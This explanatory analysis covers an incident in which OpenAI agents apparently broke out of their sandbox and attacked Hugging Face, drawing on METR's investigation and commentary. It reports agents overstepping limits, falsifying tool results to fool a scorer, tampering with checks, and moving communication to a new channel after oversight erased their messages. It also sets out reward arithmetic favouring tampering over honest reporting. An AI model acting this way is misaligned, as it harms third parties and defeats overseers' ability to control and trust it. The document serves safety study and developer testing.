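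The agents had already found a way to produce the code that proved success. They didn't submit it because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have received full marks days earlier. The attack on Hugging Face was therefore unnecessary even for the score. It showed two of the signs above, because the agents treated restrictions as obstacles and continued long after further work could help.

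Persistence doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt, to gather information for the others. Rewarding an agent for its own result wouldn't directly favour this. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the behaviour, but METR didn't investigate.

METR's conclusion about motive relies on the agents' written reasoning, and the investigators had AI models do much of the reading. The investigators warn that these models made errors and may have presented the agents too charitably. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool results the agents had falsified, in small tests of a method for deceiving the scorer. Developers who look for signs of persistence in logs should therefore keep a second record that the agent can't access and check a sample of the logs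 against it.

### Why these cases can't be traced to a training setting

OpenAI's July account doesn't disclose the discount factor, whether training used a critic, or whether the model received rewards for intermediate steps. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some context about the main model's training from the published report. The published accounts therefore give outsiders no basis for blaming any one of these settings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to examine, among other things, whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement-learning runs.

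Several settings could produce the same behaviour, including a low γ, a critic that gives credit for extra access, and a step reward for visible activity. Plain GRPO with γ = 1 could also produce it if training includes impossible tasks. Suppose one of eight attempts passes by tampering with the check and the other seven fail, including one that correctly reports that the task is impossible. The tampering attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and the honest report gets −0.38.

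This situation may have arisen at OpenAI. NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in May, agents in training had found a way to exchange help with difficult tasks, some of which they couldn't solve without hacking or other misbehaviour. Willison (2026), who is outside OpenAI, suspects in *My comment on Now we have a timeline* that training on automatically verified results is key to what went wrong. OpenAI could test this by comparing a model trained with the tasks that required misbehaviour against one trained without them, and by using restored-state comparisons to see whether circumvention raised the reward.

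Training could also spread reward hacking from one kind of task to others. Anthropic's 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, links reward hacking learned in training to wider misaligned behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide such behaviour except in particular contexts. An agent that has learned to weaken checks therefore needs testing on unrelated tasks too, including some worded like its training tasks. But a link between reward hacking and wider misaligned behaviour wouldn't show that long delays or training for patience had caused either.

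### Other explanations for the same behaviour

The new OpenAI model may have differed from earlier ones mainly in ability. OpenAI writes that earlier models were less persistent and didn't manage to find weaknesses in the sandbox. An agent that would leave its sandbox but can't find a way out looks like one that respects the boundary. Developers can separate ability from willingness by giving both models a test environment with a harmless way around a restriction that is easy enough for either to use. If only the new model uses it, the models differ in more than ability.

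Longer runs also give an agent more opportunities to attempt a circumvention. If the chance of an attempt is a constant 0.1% per turn, the agent will make at least one in about 5% of 50-turn episodes and 63% of 1,000-turn episodes. The developers should therefore compare attempts per blocked action as well as per episode. In the maintenance example, they can give the starting model and the trained agent the same number of blocked actions and see which tries to get around more of them.

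Conflicting instructions offer a third explanation. In the contest, the model had two incompatible instructions about where to publish, so part of its mistake may have been to follow the wrong one. The conflict doesn't explain why it then broke through the sandbox to do so. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, every task contained a conflict in both conditions, and the harness already applied pressure to finish. Under those pressures alone, 38.9% of the open-weights models' episodes included a violation. Adding the persistence prompt, the only change between the conditions, raised this to 68.8%. Developers can test how much a conflict contributes to a trained agent's violations by removing the conflicting instruction and leaving the restriction in place.

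### Predictable conduct and monitored deployment

Commentators disagree about how reassuring OpenAI's response is. Zvi Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, considers the behaviour exactly what researchers had long predicted of systems that pursue a goal without regard for what the user would want. He praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the details, but argues that repeatedly fixing individual failures leaves the underlying problem in place. By contrast, one of the investigators of the later Hugging Face attack titled a personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

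OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should begin with limited, monitored use and be ready to stop. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, recommends careful measurement, monitoring and transparency rather than alarm or complacency. The July account supports part of this advice. Staff noticed the behaviour while few people had access, and OpenAI withdrew the model even though this somewhat hindered its own research. But the pause couldn't undo the unauthorised publication. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, yet six later record-setting entries in the contest cited it.

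Monitoring also has to cover wherever the agent misbehaves. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier monitoring concentrated on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs, and didn't cover every training and evaluation job where models used tools. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day.

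The events in the days before the attack best support Mowshowitz's argument. METR's timeline shows that on 6 July, after agents had caused an outage, OpenAI replaced the system they were using to communicate, which erased their messages. OpenAI allowed the experiments to restart on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were exchanging messages through the new system. Replacing the system had removed the messages but had not changed what the agents would do with another opportunity. After closing one route around a restriction, developers should therefore run the task again with a different, harmless route available and see whether the agent looks for it.
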